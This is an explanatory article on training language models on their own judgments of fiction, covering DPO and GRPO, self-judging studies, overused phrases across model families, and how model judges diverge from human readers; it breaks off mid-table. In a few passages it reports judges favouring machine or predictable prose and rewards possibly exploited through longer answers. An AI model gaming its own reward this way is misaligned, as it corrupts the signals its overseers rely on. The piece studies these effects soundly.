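# What happens to style when language models are trained on their own judgments of creative writing

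## How does a model come to train on its own verdicts about stories?

In self-rewarding training, a language model grades its own texts and then learns from the grades. A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, by assigning a probability to each possible next token. Developers first train the model to predict a huge body of existing writing. They then train it further to answer requests well, which requires some signal of which answers are good. For early chatbots, human raters supplied this signal by choosing between pairs of answers. Now a language model often supplies it, and sometimes that is the same model being trained.

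A model trained on its own judgments of stories might write more and more of what it rates highly, until its prose settles into a few habits of wording, naming and plot. Those habits could also come from other sources, such as the choices of human raters or the text that all the models train on, in which case self-grading would accompany the habits without causing them. In this kind of training, the writer, which technical papers call the policy, is the model being trained, and the judge is a language model that scores stories or picks the better of two.

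### Stories have no answer key

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to produce outputs that earn a high reward. It is simplest when a program can compute the reward, for example by comparing a mathematics answer with the known result or by running a piece of code against its tests. In *Rewarding Creativity*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) argue that the idea of a single ground truth has no meaning in creative writing, so the reward has no obvious source.

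A developer could treat a human-written text as the right answer and reward the model for overlapping with it. Ou, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *SERL*, tried this on news summaries, for which human references exist. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, to share as many word sequences as possible with the reference. They then had OpenAI's GPT-4o compare the results with those of their own method, in which the model judges itself. The self-judged summaries won 295 of 300 comparisons and tied the other five. The overlap-trained model had also cut its summaries to about a fifth of the length, which may explain part of the gap. Overlap would work even less well for fiction, because two good stories from the same prompt can have hardly a sentence in common.

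The remaining option is to use human readers. Researchers still check other kinds of evaluation against human judgment, but Li and colleagues describe it as expensive and slow, and readers of fiction often disagree with one another. The number of comparisons needed is a bigger problem. In Ou and colleagues' method, the writer produces four stories per prompt, which makes six pairs, and the judge compares each pair four times. One pass through their 3,000 story prompts would take 72,000 comparisons. Li and colleagues, who hired professional screenwriters, collected a little over 4,000.

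### One round of training

A round is one cycle of writing, judging and updating the writer. The writer first produces several stories from the same prompt. The stories differ because the writer draws each token at random from its probabilities.

The judge then reads the stories. When the same model writes and judges, the two roles differ only in the instruction that precedes the text. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) includes an instruction for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, which judged a model learning to write stories of about 1,000 words. The judge is told to write a detailed critique and then give a number. The instruction requires logical coherence and technical control, with an explicit statement that no theme is preferred. In *UniCreative* (2026), a critic model writes five scoring criteria for each request, and for long fiction it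 is directed toward plot structure, character growth, foreshadowing, atmosphere and pacing. Ou and colleagues have the judge choose between two stories, reasoning that both people and models compare more reliably than they score. They also swap the order of the stories in half the comparisons. Without the swap, their judge came to favour whichever story was second.

Training then uses the verdicts to change the model. Suppose a judge scores four stories 9, 7, 6 and 2 out of ten. The two main methods use these scores differently.

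| Story | Score | Role in DPO | Advantage in GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | preferred | +1.18 |
| B | 7 | unused | +0.39 |
| C | 6 | unused | 0 |
| D | 2 | rejected | −1.57 |

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns from pairs of a preferred and a rejected text. A common recipe pairs the highest-scoring story with the lowest. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_w$ for the winner, $y_l$ for the loser and $\pi(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a model gives a story. The loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

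$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the writer and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, usually a frozen copy of the writer from the start of the round. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training on this loss raises the probability of story A relative to that of story D. The constant $\beta$ sets how far the writer must move from the reference to lower the loss by a given amount. At the start, the two models assign the same probabilities, so the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.69. If training raises the log-probability of A by 5 and lowers that of D by 5, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the loss falls to 0.31. Spread over a few hundred tokens, a change of 5 alters the log-probability of each token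 only slightly.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) uses the whole group. Each story's advantage $A_i$ is its reward $r_i$ minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_4)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_4)}$$

The mean in the example is 6 and the standard deviation is about 2.55, which gives the figures in the table. Training raises the probability of every token in a story when the story's advantage is positive and lowers it when the advantage is negative. A clipping rule limits how much one update can gain from changing a token's probability, and many versions add a penalty for distance from a reference model.

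Both formulas affect style because they apply a verdict on the whole story to every token in it. If story A won for its ending and also happened to open on a humming neon sign, the update makes both the ending and the sign more likely. The effect on the sign averages out over many groups if neon signs turn up in losing stories too, but not if the judge scores stories even slightly higher for having them. GRPO also discards the size of the judge's preference. Scores of 9.0, 8.8, 8.7 and 8.3 produce the same four advantages as 9, 7, 6 and 2.

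The round then repeats with the updated writer. An outside judge keeps the same standard of taste, but in self-rewarding training the update also changes the judge, so a small preference may compound.

Theoretical analyses sometimes replace the judge with a simpler reward. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) defines the reward for a text as the log-probability that the current model gives it, then uses a square-loss relative of DPO to fit the next model to differences in that reward. Without any scaling factor, a story twice as likely as its rival becomes four times as likely after one exact update. The verdicts of a judge that writes a critique and picks a winner need not follow probability in this way. Results from Ou and colleagues also suggest some caution about the simplification. They tried a method that rewards a model's confidence in its own output, but could not get it to train properly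 on stories even after extensive tuning.

### The first self-rewarding models

The current method of training a model on its own verdicts dates from January 2024, when *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) described experiments at Meta and New York University. At the time, developers typically trained a reward model, a network that learns from pairwise human choices to give each text a single score, and then froze it. Anthropic's Constitutional AI had already replaced many of the human choices with a language model's, but it too used them to train a fixed scorer. Yuan and colleagues objected that a frozen scorer cannot improve while the writer does, so they had one model do both the writing and the scoring.

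The researchers started from Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, and fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of judging whose rankings agreed with human ones. A separate fixed model then generated new prompts. For each prompt, the model being trained wrote four answers and scored each one three times on a five-point scale. The answers with the highest and lowest average scores became a DPO pair, unless they tied. The first batch had 3,964 pairs and the second had 6,942. The paper counts three iterations, but the first is the fine-tuning on human data, so the model trained on its own verdicts only twice. The process also relied on some outside judgment, because the researchers used Anthropic's Claude 2 to decide when to stop each training run.

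On general requests, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 9.9% to 15.4% and then to 20.4%. Its agreement with human rankings rose slightly, from 78.7% of pairs to 81.7%. The average answer also more than doubled in length. Yuan and colleagues concede that length may have helped the scores and that they had not studied how the model might exploit its own reward.

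None of this measured fiction. The closest figure is a combined GPT-4 grade for categories including writing, roleplay, science and the humanities, which rose from 8.55 to 9.10 out of ten. The scoring instruction would be poorly suited to fiction, since it awards its fourth point to a response "clearly written from an AI Assistant's perspective". *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) notes that later self-rewarding methods also focused mainly on instruction following.

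Later evidence also weakens the claim that the judge improves along with the writer. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), a follow-up, ran self-rewarding training for four iterations on the much smaller Llama 3 8B. The judge's agreement with people rose from 62.8% to 64.1% after two iterations, dropped to 60.2% after the third and ended at 61.5%, which suggests that a model can keep learning from its own verdicts even as they agree less with human ones.

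### Four kinds of judge

A developer can choose among four kinds of judge. A self-judge is the same model that writes the stories, given a different instruction. A sibling judge comes from the writer's model family, for example another size or an earlier checkpoint, and an unrelated judge comes from a different family. The fourth kind is a reward model trained on human choices, whose standard comes from people, at least in principle. The choice matters because judges may favour their own text, and a self-judge would bring that preference into training most directly.

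In *Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models*, Wei, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to write Chinese greetings for festivals and other occasions. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that judges its own output on tasks including creative writing.

| Arrangement | System | Writer and judge | Texts | Other influences on the reward |
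|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-judge | Yuan and colleagues | Llama 2 70B in both roles | General requests | Human-written seed answers and rankings |
| Self-judge | Ou and colleagues | Qwen3-8B in both roles | Story continuations of about 200 words | A written rubric; corrections for order and length |
| Self-judge | *Kimi K2 Technical Report* | Kimi K2 in both roles | Creative writing among many tasks | Preference data, rubrics, tasks with checkable answers |
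| Sibling judge, by family | Li and colleagues | A Qwen2.5 judge for a Qwen 72B writer | Story continuations from an outline | Screenwriters, Gemini and Claude |
| Unrelated judge, though its kinship is unclear | Wei and colleagues | A separate judge for a Qwen2.5-7B writer | Chinese greetings | Written principles; labelled examples |
| Reward model on human choices, in part | Li and colleagues | As above | As above | As above |

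Ou and colleagues come closest to training a model entirely on its own judgments of fiction. Each story's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins, and GRPO optimizes this reward with no penalty for distance from a reference model. The judge is also rewarded whenever a single verdict agrees with the ranking derived from all its verdicts, which trains it to be consistent with itself. Because no human judgments are used, the judge can earn this reward even if it consistently prefers the wrong things.

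After 48 training steps, GPT-4o gave the trained model a 61.5% win rate over the original Qwen3-8B on story continuations. The trained model had 78 wins, 213 ties and 9 losses, and ties make up most of the win rate because each counts as half a win. The stories also grew by about a fifth, despite a rule that compared only texts of similar length and favoured the shorter winner. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the trained model won 250 to 4, but the untrained Qwen3-8B had already won 197 to 9. Most of that gap therefore didn't come from self-judging, and it may reflect GPT-4o's taste as much as the quality of the fiction. The researchers checked GPT-4o's judgments against those of another OpenAI model, on summaries, but not against those of human readers.

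They also ran the method of Yuan and colleagues on the same story prompts, without its human seed data, and had GPT-4o compare each iteration's stories with those of their own finished model. The finished model's win rate fell from 73.5% against the first iteration to 61.7% against the second and 55.2% against the third, so the self-rewarded stories improved each time by GPT-4o's judgment. A simpler variant, in which the model compares its own stories and learns from the pairs as it goes, performed as well as the full system. On this evidence, several forms of self-judging can raise a model's score with an outside judge, but the scores don't show how the prose changed. The one sample story in the paper places its heroes, Kael and Lira, under "neon-lit grids", a phrase GPT-4o singles out for praise. A competing story by another self-trained version of Qwen3-8B opens on a "neon haze".

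Wei and colleagues compared two sources of reward for training a model to write greetings. One was a reward model trained on 7,896 preferences, which a group of cooperating language models had produced by debating the merits of each text. The other was a separate language model that used a set of written principles to mark each greeting good or bad. Human experts rated 57.6% of the writing model's greetings for common festivals as excellent before training, and 95.0% after training with the principle-guided judge. Training with the reward model gave a similar 94.6%, but it converged only when the writing model had first been trained on example greetings. The study shows that people can like writing shaped by a model's judgments, but greetings are short and conventional, which makes them a weak test for stories.

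Li and colleagues wanted a judge closer to professional taste. Their reward model writes an analysis of two stories before choosing between them. They first trained it to imitate the reasoning of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on about 1,400 of the screenwriters' pairs, using pairs where Gemini agreed with the human choice whichever story came first. They then trained it on the remaining human pairs and on pairs where Gemini and Claude agreed. The writing model therefore learns from a mix of human preferences and those of models from two other laboratories. On 500 new pairs, the reward model matched the experts 68.3% of the time, compared with 60.0% for Gemini, 62.0% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 54.1% for a conventional reward model that outputs only a score. Guessing would reach 50%, so even the best judge may have many preferences that screenwriters do not share. People still preferred the writing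 model's stories after reinforcement learning to those it wrote before, by 72.4% to 17.5%.

### What the laboratories do not publish

Kimi K2 is the clearest public case of a large released model training on its own verdicts about creative writing. According to the *Kimi K2 Technical Report*, the model ranks its own outputs by comparing them in pairs against a set of rubrics. Like GRPO, its update subtracts the group's mean reward from each output's reward, but it fits the difference with a squared error and does not divide by the standard deviation. Moonshot starts training at a high sampling temperature, which makes unlikely words more common, and lowers it later. The report names creative writing as a task that needs the early variety.

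The critic learns from more than its own judgments. Moonshot first trained it on preference data, and keeps updating it during training on problems with checkable answers. *Kimi K2: Open Agentic Intelligence* describes this as using verifiable rewards to improve the estimation of rewards that can't be verified. Whether practice on mathematics improves a model's judgment of dialogue is an open question, and the report doesn't test it separately. The rubrics it prints concern clarity, conversational fluency and an objective tone, and forbid opening compliments. They don't cover plot, voice or imagery. The model may also weigh most rubrics against what the report calls its "internal priors", which lets its existing taste directly affect the reward. Moonshot warns that the scheme may favour confident, assertive answers. Moonshot's evidence on fiction is an 85.0% win rate on the creative-writing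 part of a benchmark that another language model grades.

Moonshot has not released its in-house preference data or the rubrics its staff wrote for particular kinds of request, where instructions about stories would most likely appear. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google appear to have published less than Moonshot about which model grades their current models' fiction, what instructions it follows, and whether it changes along with the model being trained. Anyone who suspects that a judge gave those models a particular habit has to infer it from the stories.

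## What is a house style, and do models from different laboratories share one?

A house style is the set of habits in wording, naming, imagery and plot that recur across a model's stories whatever the prompt. Readers can't identify it from a single story, because a heroine called Elara whose heart hammers against her ribs is unremarkable unless she keeps appearing in other stories. A slop marker is one such habit, a word, phrase or construction that models use far more often than human writers do.

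Homogenization is a loss of variety, either among one model's stories or between different models' stories, and one can happen without the other. If one laboratory's model calls every heroine Elara and another's calls every heroine Mara, each has lost nearly all its variety in names, but a reader could easily tell the two models apart. If both models choose evenly from the same fifty names, each is fairly varied, but a reader couldn't tell from the names which model wrote a story. A model that trains on its own verdicts would most directly lose variety among its own stories, while models from different laboratories would need something in common to grow alike.

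The studies in this section measured finished models, or models partway through ordinary training, and none varied the judge. They describe the style that a theory of self-judging would have to explain, but they don't test that theory.

### Counting habits against human writing

Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025), in *Antislop*, measured overuse with what this account calls the slop ratio. For a pattern $p$, it is

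$$\rho(p) = \frac{f_{\text{LLM}}(p)}{f_{\text{human}}(p)}$$

where $f_{\text{LLM}}$ is the pattern's frequency in the model's text and $f_{\text{human}}$ its frequency in human text. Suppose that 2,000 stories of 1,000 words each contain the name "Elara" 3,400 times, which is 1,700 times per million words. If human writers use the name once in 50 million words, or 0.02 times per million, the ratio is 1,700 / 0.02 = 85,000.

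Those counts are invented, but the result is close to the real one. Paech and colleagues had gemma-3-12b, a small open model from Google, write 2,000 stories from prompts posted on Reddit. These were some of its highest ratios:

| Pattern | Kind | Slop ratio (rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| Elara | Name | 85,500 |
| unsettlingly | Single word | 3,830 |
| shimmered | Single word | 2,880 |
| stammered | Single word | 2,040 |
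| heart hammered ribs | Three-word pattern | 1,190 |
| voice trembling slightly | Three-word pattern | 730 |
| said voice devoid | Three-word pattern | 690 |
| felt profound sense | Three-word pattern | 550 |

The researchers removed common function words before counting phrases, so "heart hammered ribs" covers "her heart hammered against her ribs". They found similarly high ratios in models from Mistral and Meta.

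A pattern can have a high ratio and still be rare. "Elara" scores so high partly because people hardly ever use the name, which makes the denominator tiny. The construction "It's not X, it's Y" reaches only 6.3 times the human rate in some models, but people use it too, so even a modest ratio can mean many sentences. Raw counts are therefore a useful check. One Mistral model produced the pattern "eyes never leaving" 102 times in response to 96 prompts.

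The choice of human text also matters. For single words, Paech and colleagues used wordfreq, a software library of word frequencies in general English. Novelists write "stammered" more often than journalists do, so part of the word's ratio reflects the difference between fiction and general English. For phrases, they used Reddit stories and out-of-copyright books from Project Gutenberg, a fairer comparison, although the older books differ somewhat from contemporary fiction.

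To compare models, the researchers built a "fingerprint" for each one from its 120 most overused words, 40 most overused two-word patterns and 40 most overused three-word patterns. A pattern had to appear in answers to at least three prompts, which excluded names repeated in only one long story. They then grouped the models by how similar their pattern rankings were. Models from the same family clustered together, and the families differed enough that the researchers recommend removing slop with a separate list of patterns for each model.

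The lists also overlap a great deal. "Flickered" is on 66 of the 67 models' lists, and "voice barely whisper" is on 46. About half the models overuse "air thick scent". So models from different laboratories seem to share a stock of phrases and differ in which ones they use most.

Some of the overlap probably comes from the prompts, because every model answered the same ones while the human writers in the comparison were writing about other things. "Containment" is on 78% of the lists and "addendum" on 75%. It would be odd for dozens of models to favour these words in stories generally, but a handful of prompts asking for a case file on a captured monster would explain both.

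### A million poems

Matthews and Hamilton (2026), in *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, used 70,680 prompts to reduce the influence of any one of them. They combined 15 poetic forms with 248 subjects and had 19 models each write a request for every combination. Sixteen open models from Alibaba, Meta, Mistral, Google, OpenAI and the Allen Institute for AI then each answered every prompt, producing about 1.13 million poems.

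Every model used "light" in more than 40% of its poems, and the smallest Mistral model used it in 65%. Other habits were specific to one family. Google's Gemma models used "plea" in 26% to 53% of their poems, depending on model size, while no other model used it in more than 2%. OpenAI's model used "quiet" in 66% of its poems, and Alibaba's Qwen models used "world" in up to 63% of theirs.

Openings and titles followed a similar pattern. Mistral's models began 16.8% of their poems with "in twilight's hush", and OpenAI's began 7.9% with "in the hush". At least two model families used each of the most common openings, except those about dust motes, which only Gemma's models used. The researchers had not asked for titles, but many models supplied them, and 11 models wrote a total of 1,219 poems called "The Weight of Light".

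To compare vocabulary more generally, Matthews and Hamilton divided the number of distinct content words that appear in both poems of a pair by the number that appear in either. If two poems have 30 such words each and share seven, the score is 7/53, or about 0.13. Averaged over poems on the same subject and in the same form, Qwen's two smallest models were the most repetitive, at 0.148, while the Allen Institute's OLMo models scored about 0.096. All the scores were higher than those for randomly paired poems, as expected for poems on the same subject.

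The models use many different words, and even the weakest rhymer rhymed 3,794 of them. But the most common 1% of content words made up between 46% and 62% of all the occurrences the researchers counted, compared with 25% in a set of 1,442 human poems. The researchers treat the human figure as a rough reference because that set is far smaller and contains published poetry. Size alone could widen the gap, because a bigger collection picks up more rare words, so its top 1% covers more words. The word counts for individual families don't have this problem, but they describe English poems and may not apply to stories.

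### How alike are different models' answers?

Two stories can tell the same tale in different words, and a count of shared words would miss the similarity. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) therefore measured similarity of meaning. They took 100 open-ended requests from real conversations with chatbots, such as a request for a metaphor about time, and collected 50 answers to each from more than 70 models. A separate model turned each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that can be treated as a direction, with similar meanings given similar directions. The similarity of two embeddings is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way and close to 0 when they are unrelated.

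A single model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, while answers chosen at random from the whole collection had a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2. The most similar models were DeepSeek-V3 and a Qwen model, from two Chinese companies, but DeepSeek-V3 also reached 0.81 with OpenAI's GPT-4o. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both produced the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our".

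Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that this comparison exaggerates the likeness, because random pairs mostly answer different requests. An advertisement for a phone case will differ from a metaphor about time whoever writes them. They instead compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Half of these pairs scored above about 0.7, and between 20% and 32% scored above 0.8. The lowest average between two models in the original study, 0.71, is therefore about typical for answers that express different ideas in response to the same request.

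Some of the effect remains. In the original data, 61% of pairs from the same model scored above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. That is two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas.

Another of Jiang and colleagues' measurements is harder to interpret. They pooled answers from 25 models, picked out the 50 most similar answers to each request, and found that these came from about eight models. If the models had nothing in common, all 50 would come from one model. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that if the models were interchangeable, the 50 would come from about 22. Eight is closer to one than to 22, but nobody knows how many writers the 50 most similar answers would come from in a group of 25 humans.

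The metaphors about time are easier to judge because one can count them. Jiang and colleagues described two clusters of answers, one about rivers and one about weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 label 2,150 answers from 43 of the original models. Of those answers, 90.2% compared time to a river and only 3.3% mentioned weaving. The models had one dominant image and some rare ones, so the original description was wrong and understated how much they agreed.

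People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so the models' agreement on that metaphor is not necessarily a fault. Jiang and colleagues collected no human answers. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some from paid online workers, but suspected that a language model had written most of the answers, so they did not use them.

In *We're Different, We're the Same* (2025), Wenger and Kenett gave the same creativity tests to a group of models and a group of people, and the models' answers varied much less. The gap remained after they allowed for similarities between the models and for differences in how models and people structure an answer. They caution that results on certain tests do not prove that models are homogeneous in all creative tasks. The tests also called for short answers, which are very different from stories. Still, the study weakens the argument that models are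 only as alike as any group of writers given the same task.

It is less clear whether the habits grow stronger with each new release. A good test would give the same story prompts to successive models from one laboratory and count the same slop markers each time. None of these studies does that, and none shows a steady rise. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) cites two studies of linguistic richness in which newer models wrote less like people than older ones did, but a model can have a narrow vocabulary without overusing slop markers such as "flickered". Schaeffer and colleagues found the river metaphor in 80.5% of answers from 15 more recent models, compared with 90.2% in the older set, which is weak evidence of a decline. However, the two sets come from different laboratories, and some newer models offered several metaphors at once. Among the newer answers that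 settled on one metaphor, the figure was 85.1%.

### Explanations that need no self-judging

The simplest explanation is that the models learned from much the same text. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), a study of how models make legal judgments, suggests that overlapping training data probably makes models more alike, especially data from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. If thousands of pages compare time to a river, every model trained on those pages will learn the comparison.

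Fortier and colleagues looked for shared habits in three base models, which are trained only to predict text and not to act as assistants. When they gave Meta's Llama 3.1 the unfinished sentence "Here is a metaphor about time: time is", it produced varied images, including a rubber band and a worm. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." in front of the sentence, as a chatbot might, 87% of its answers compared time to a river. The OLMo and Qwen base models compared time to a thief in 85% and 76% of answers. All three models most often compared doubt to a shadow and language to a bridge.

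This shows that a model can have strong preferences before anyone has rated its answers, but those preferences may not have come from human writing. Web pages collected in recent years contain a lot of chatbot output, and a cheerful "Happy to help" may lead a model to imitate that output. Fortier and colleagues also report that how often an image appears in the training text does not, by itself, predict which image a model will settle on.

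**Training on another model's outputs** would spread habits more directly. Developers often train one model on another's answers, and the new model can pick up the old one's quirks along with its skills. Jiang and colleagues suggest that this and shared data sources may explain why models from different laboratories resemble each other, but they had no access to the private training sets that could settle the question. Copying would best explain habits that people don't have. A model could learn about rivers from many kinds of text, but a name as rare as "Elara" has fewer possible sources.

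**Human raters' taste for familiar text** could also make models more conventional. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) call this taste typicality bias. They draw on cognitive psychology to argue that people who compare answers systematically favour the more familiar one, and that this is central to the loss of variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) summarises evidence that raters tend to choose the answer to which a base model assigns a higher probability, even when both answers are equally correct. Collecting more ratings doesn't help, because the new raters have the same taste.

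A short calculation shows how such a taste could narrow a model's writing. Suppose that the reward for a story is its quality, $r$, plus a bonus of $\alpha$ times the log-probability that the reference model gives it. If training maximises this reward, with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the reference model, the best possible writer is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

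If the reference model would produce two equally good stories 60% and 40% of the time, a model trained without the bonus keeps those proportions. With the bonus, the trained model produces the likelier story 69% of the time if $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, and 88% of the time if $\alpha$ is four times $\beta$. The calculation is the same whatever the source of the bonus. A reward model trained on human choices could therefore narrow a model's range of writing in the same way as a language model that favors its own predictable prose, and the finished stories might not show which was used.

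**Supervised fine-tuning**, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, comes before this kind of preference training. Fortier and colleagues tested two sizes each of OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers released versions from each stage. For most of Jiang and colleagues' 100 requests, a model's answers already had an average similarity above 0.7 after supervised fine-tuning. Later training with DPO, and with rewards for answers that a program can check, raised it only modestly. Measures of repeated wording showed much the same pattern. A similarity of 0.7 is a weak sign of shared ideas, given what Schaeffer and colleagues found, but the small change between stages still suggests that later training did little to make the answers more alike.

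The example answers seem to strengthen some habits much more easily than others. Fortier and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama base model on about 1,000 examples, including a single metaphor for each of five subjects. When the metaphor used the image that was already most common in the model's answers, that image appeared in 48% to 92% of its new answers. When the metaphor used food instead, as in "Time is a sandwich", the model did not adopt it and mostly kept using its earlier images. The model began to use an implausible metaphor about time only after the training examples included five to seven copies of it.

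But supervised fine-tuning doesn't always reduce variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that a fine-tuned model can end up more or less varied than its target, depending on the model and the data. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), which compares 13 versions of OLMo 3 on 15 tasks, also finds that the data matters. Two lines of these models went through the same sequence of training methods with different data and lost different amounts of variety. A laboratory's choice of examples could therefore give its models habits that others lack, while laboratories that buy or generate similar examples could end up with models that write similar prose.

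### What a judge would predict

These explanations make different predictions about which habits laboratories should share, and so do two arrangements that involve a judge.

| Source of the habits | Habits shared between laboratories | Habits of a single family |
|---|---|---|
| Shared pretraining text | Images and phrases already common in that text | Few, except where the training text differs |
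| Another model's outputs | That model's quirks, including names that people rarely use | Quirks of models that learned from a different source |
| Raters' taste for familiar text | Conventional wording, which grows during preference training | Few, unless the raters or their instructions differ |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Habits in examples that several laboratories use | Habits in a laboratory's own examples |
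| One judge used by several laboratories | Whatever that judge rewards, growing in every model it scores | Habits that make no difference to its scores |
| A separate self-judge in each laboratory | Mainly habits that the models had before | Each model's own habits, growing with each round |

"Light", the river and the shadow fit the first and third rows well because they are common in human writing and a rater would find them familiar, but "Elara" fits those rows badly. Gemma's "plea" must come from something particular to Google's models, which could be the examples, the judge or the training text. The word is also half as frequent in the largest Gemma model as in the smallest, so a family's training doesn't determine how strong a habit is.

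Self-judging alone would tend to make laboratories' styles diverge, because each model would reinforce its own preferences. It could strengthen a habit that all the models already had, but it would not explain how they came to have it. Similar styles across laboratories are therefore poor evidence of self-judging. A shared judge is a better candidate for explaining the similarity. Li and colleagues, for example, trained a Qwen writer partly on the preferences of Gemini and Claude. If many developers relied on the same one or two judges, their models could pick up the same mannerisms without being trained on each other's stories.

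A shared judge and copied outputs could affect a model's prose in very similar ways, but at different times. Copied habits should appear as soon as the model has learned from the examples, while a judge's influence should grow as it scores more stories. In OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, most of the measured similarity was present before preference training began, so a judge used in that training is unlikely to be the main cause. But a judge may have helped train the models that wrote some of the examples, and its preferences could then reach a new model before it had scored any of that model's stories.

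## What do language-model judges reward in a story?

The most direct way to learn what language-model judges favour is to have models and people judge the same stories. The studies that have done this did not then train a writing model on the verdicts, and their judges mostly read other authors' work. Their evidence therefore applies more to reward models and to judges unrelated to the writer than to models judging their own writing.

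### The same stories, rated by people and by a model

Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, took 100 stories that people had posted on Reddit's WritingPrompts forum and had five models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Mistral, write 20 more each. Without revealing who wrote each story, they asked 115 people and one model, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, to rate stories from 1 to 5 on eleven qualities. Llama rated each quality in a separate request so that one score could not influence the next.

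| Quality | People: human stories | People: machine stories | Llama: human stories | Llama: machine stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |
| Effectiveness | 3.32 | 3.48 | 4.61 | 5.00 |
| Elaboration (richness of detail) | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |
| Fluency | 3.44 | 3.63 | 4.43 | 5.00 |
| Flexibility (variety of perspectives) | 3.04 | 3.23 | 4.34 | 4.98 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
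| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Usefulness (relevance to the prompt) | 3.03 | 3.12 | 3.53 | 4.07 |
| Value | 2.90 | 3.08 | 4.65 | 5.00 |
| Creativity overall | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |

People gave the machine stories higher average scores on ten of the eleven qualities, but only the differences in authenticity and elaboration were statistically significant. Llama gave them higher average scores on all eleven, and every difference was significant. On six qualities, including originality and overall creativity, it gave every machine story a 5.

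Llama gave so many perfect scores that it is hard to tell how strongly it prefers the machine stories. On overall creativity, Llama rated them 0.10 higher than the human stories, and people rated them 0.11 higher. On elaboration, people favored the machine stories by more than Llama did. But Llama gave the human stories almost full marks on both measures, which left little room to score the machine stories higher. The disagreement is clearer on measures where Llama had more room. On novelty, it rated the machine stories 0.70 higher, compared with 0.15 for people. People also rated the human stories slightly higher on surprise, and Llama did not.

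Llama wrote none of the stories, so what Tutone and colleagues call a self-preference is an unrelated judge's preference for machine prose in general. Their human and machine stories also answered different prompts, which could explain some of the gap. Most of the human raters were native Italian speakers, who could choose to read the stories in translation. Gemini had translated the human stories, so some raters may have been comparing one model's prose with another's.

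Llama was also poor at ranking the human stories against one another. The rank correlation between its rankings and people's was 0.31 for elaboration, 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise, where 1 means the rankings match and about 0 means they are unrelated. Llama's creativity scores most closely followed its elaboration scores, while people's creativity scores were more closely tied to novelty, originality, surprise and value.

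Some evidence suggests that the judge favoured predictable text. Llama's scores on all eleven qualities, oddly including originality, tended to fall as a story's perplexity rose. Perplexity is the exponential of the surprise score, which is the average negative log-probability per token that a reading model gives a story. Part of the pattern may come from mixing two groups of stories, because among the machine stories alone the relation was very weak and in the opposite direction. People also rated predictable stories slightly higher, with a correlation of −0.23 between perplexity and effectiveness.

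A judge's preference for machine prose over human prose may matter less in training than these results suggest. In self-rewarding training, the same model writes all the candidate stories, so the judge can shape its style only by scoring some of them higher than others. If every story gets a 5, the model learns nothing from them under GRPO. Llama's scores barely separated one machine story from another.

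### How often do judges choose the story that readers chose?

Asking a judge to choose between stories avoids the problem of perfect scores. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) tests judges on 2,480 pairs of Reddit stories, counting the story with more upvotes as the readers' choice. It includes a pair only if the more popular story was also the newer one, so that the story's extra votes can't be explained by its having been up longer. *StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) has judges pick the best of four stories, most of them written by models. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) combines five existing sets of pairs, covering fiction and other prose. Writing experts had judged four of the sets, and members of the public the fifth.

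| Test | Source of the "right" choice | Guessing | Best model without special training | Best reward model trained for the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fein and colleagues | Reddit votes | 50% | 73% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 78% |
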